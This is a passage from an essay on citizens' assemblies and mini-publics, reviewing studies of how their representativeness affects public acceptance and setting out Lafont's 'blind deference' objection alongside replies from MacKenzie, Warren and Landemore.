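In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, a study of 1,308 people, Micha Germann (2025) found that they considered a decision-making process more legitimate when a mini-public had taken part in it. But even a small bias in the mini-public's membership reduced this benefit substantially, and a large bias removed it. Most real mini-publics have some bias, so an industry that wants to discredit one can criticise how its members were selected. Some critics of the French convention did this, questioning whether its members had really been chosen at random.

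*Fair Enough?* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2024) used a real assembly, the citizens' assembly on climate that Luxembourg's government commissioned in 2022. The researchers told survey respondents how well it represented various social and political groups. This information had little effect on most people's willingness to accept the recommendations. But people who had been neutral or hostile towards mini-publics became more accepting when they learned that the assembly represented their own group fairly, and supporters of mini-publics became less accepting when they learned that it left some groups out.

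Paulis and colleagues also review earlier research, which found that people's judgement of a forum depended most on whether they liked its recommendations, and less on its process. A farmer who would lose money from an emissions tax is unlikely to accept it just because 89 per cent of an assembly did.

A small gain in acceptance helps a politician only when a decision is already close. Suppose a farm tax would lose a governing party 30,000 votes among farming families and win it 20,000 elsewhere. If the assembly's support added 5,000 votes, the party would still lose 5,000 overall. If the tax would have won 27,000 votes without the assembly, the same 5,000 would turn a net loss of 3,000 into a net gain of 2,000. We have no real figures of this kind, because the experiments measure how people feel about a process or a decision, not how they vote a year or two later, after an opposing campaign.

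### Should citizens defer to a body they did not choose?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to using a forum's verdict in this way even when the public would accept it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), she argues that advocates of mini-publics make two conflicting claims. They say that the members speak for the public because they resemble it, and that the members' judgement deserves weight because they have learned and deliberated. But members who have changed their minds no longer hold the views of the people they resemble.

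If a mini-public's recommendations become policy, everyone else has to obey conclusions they may disagree with, reached by strangers whose discussions they did not follow. Voters did not choose these people and cannot remove them as they could a politician. Lafont calls the demand that citizens accept such conclusions "blind deference". She fears that it would leave the public as uninformed as before and even less able to influence the laws it lives under.

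Most mini-publics only advise, which answers the objection that others should not have to defer to them. But it also leaves a government free to give in to an industry that opposes the recommendations.

Another reply is that citizens already defer to others on most questions. Hardly anyone reads the evidence on pesticide safety, and people rely on parties, newspapers or campaign groups instead. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that a mini-public can be a better guide than these, because its members have no career or business to protect. Someone who follows it for that reason is not deferring blindly if they have some grounds to believe the forum was independent and well informed. But a forum captured by an industry would mislead the same person, and they would find it difficult to distinguish from an independent one.

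In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues that people can be authorised to speak for others without being elected. She argues that a lottery is democratic in its own way, because everyone has an equal chance of serving, and that the public could authorise an assembly by voting to create it. That vote would give the assembly a mandate. Voters might also be able to change its powers or abolish it, but they still could not punish a particular group of members for a bad decision.

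Lafont would keep mini-publics, but she thinks they should help the public to think, for example by showing where informed opinion differs from current policy or pointing out arguments that the press has neglected. A referendum on an assembly's proposal, as in Ireland or British Columbia, largely meets her objection, because the whole electorate makes the final decision and the assembly's members have to persuade other voters. But a referendum is a slower and riskier way to defeat an organised interest than letting the assembly decide, since the interest can spend money persuading the same voters.
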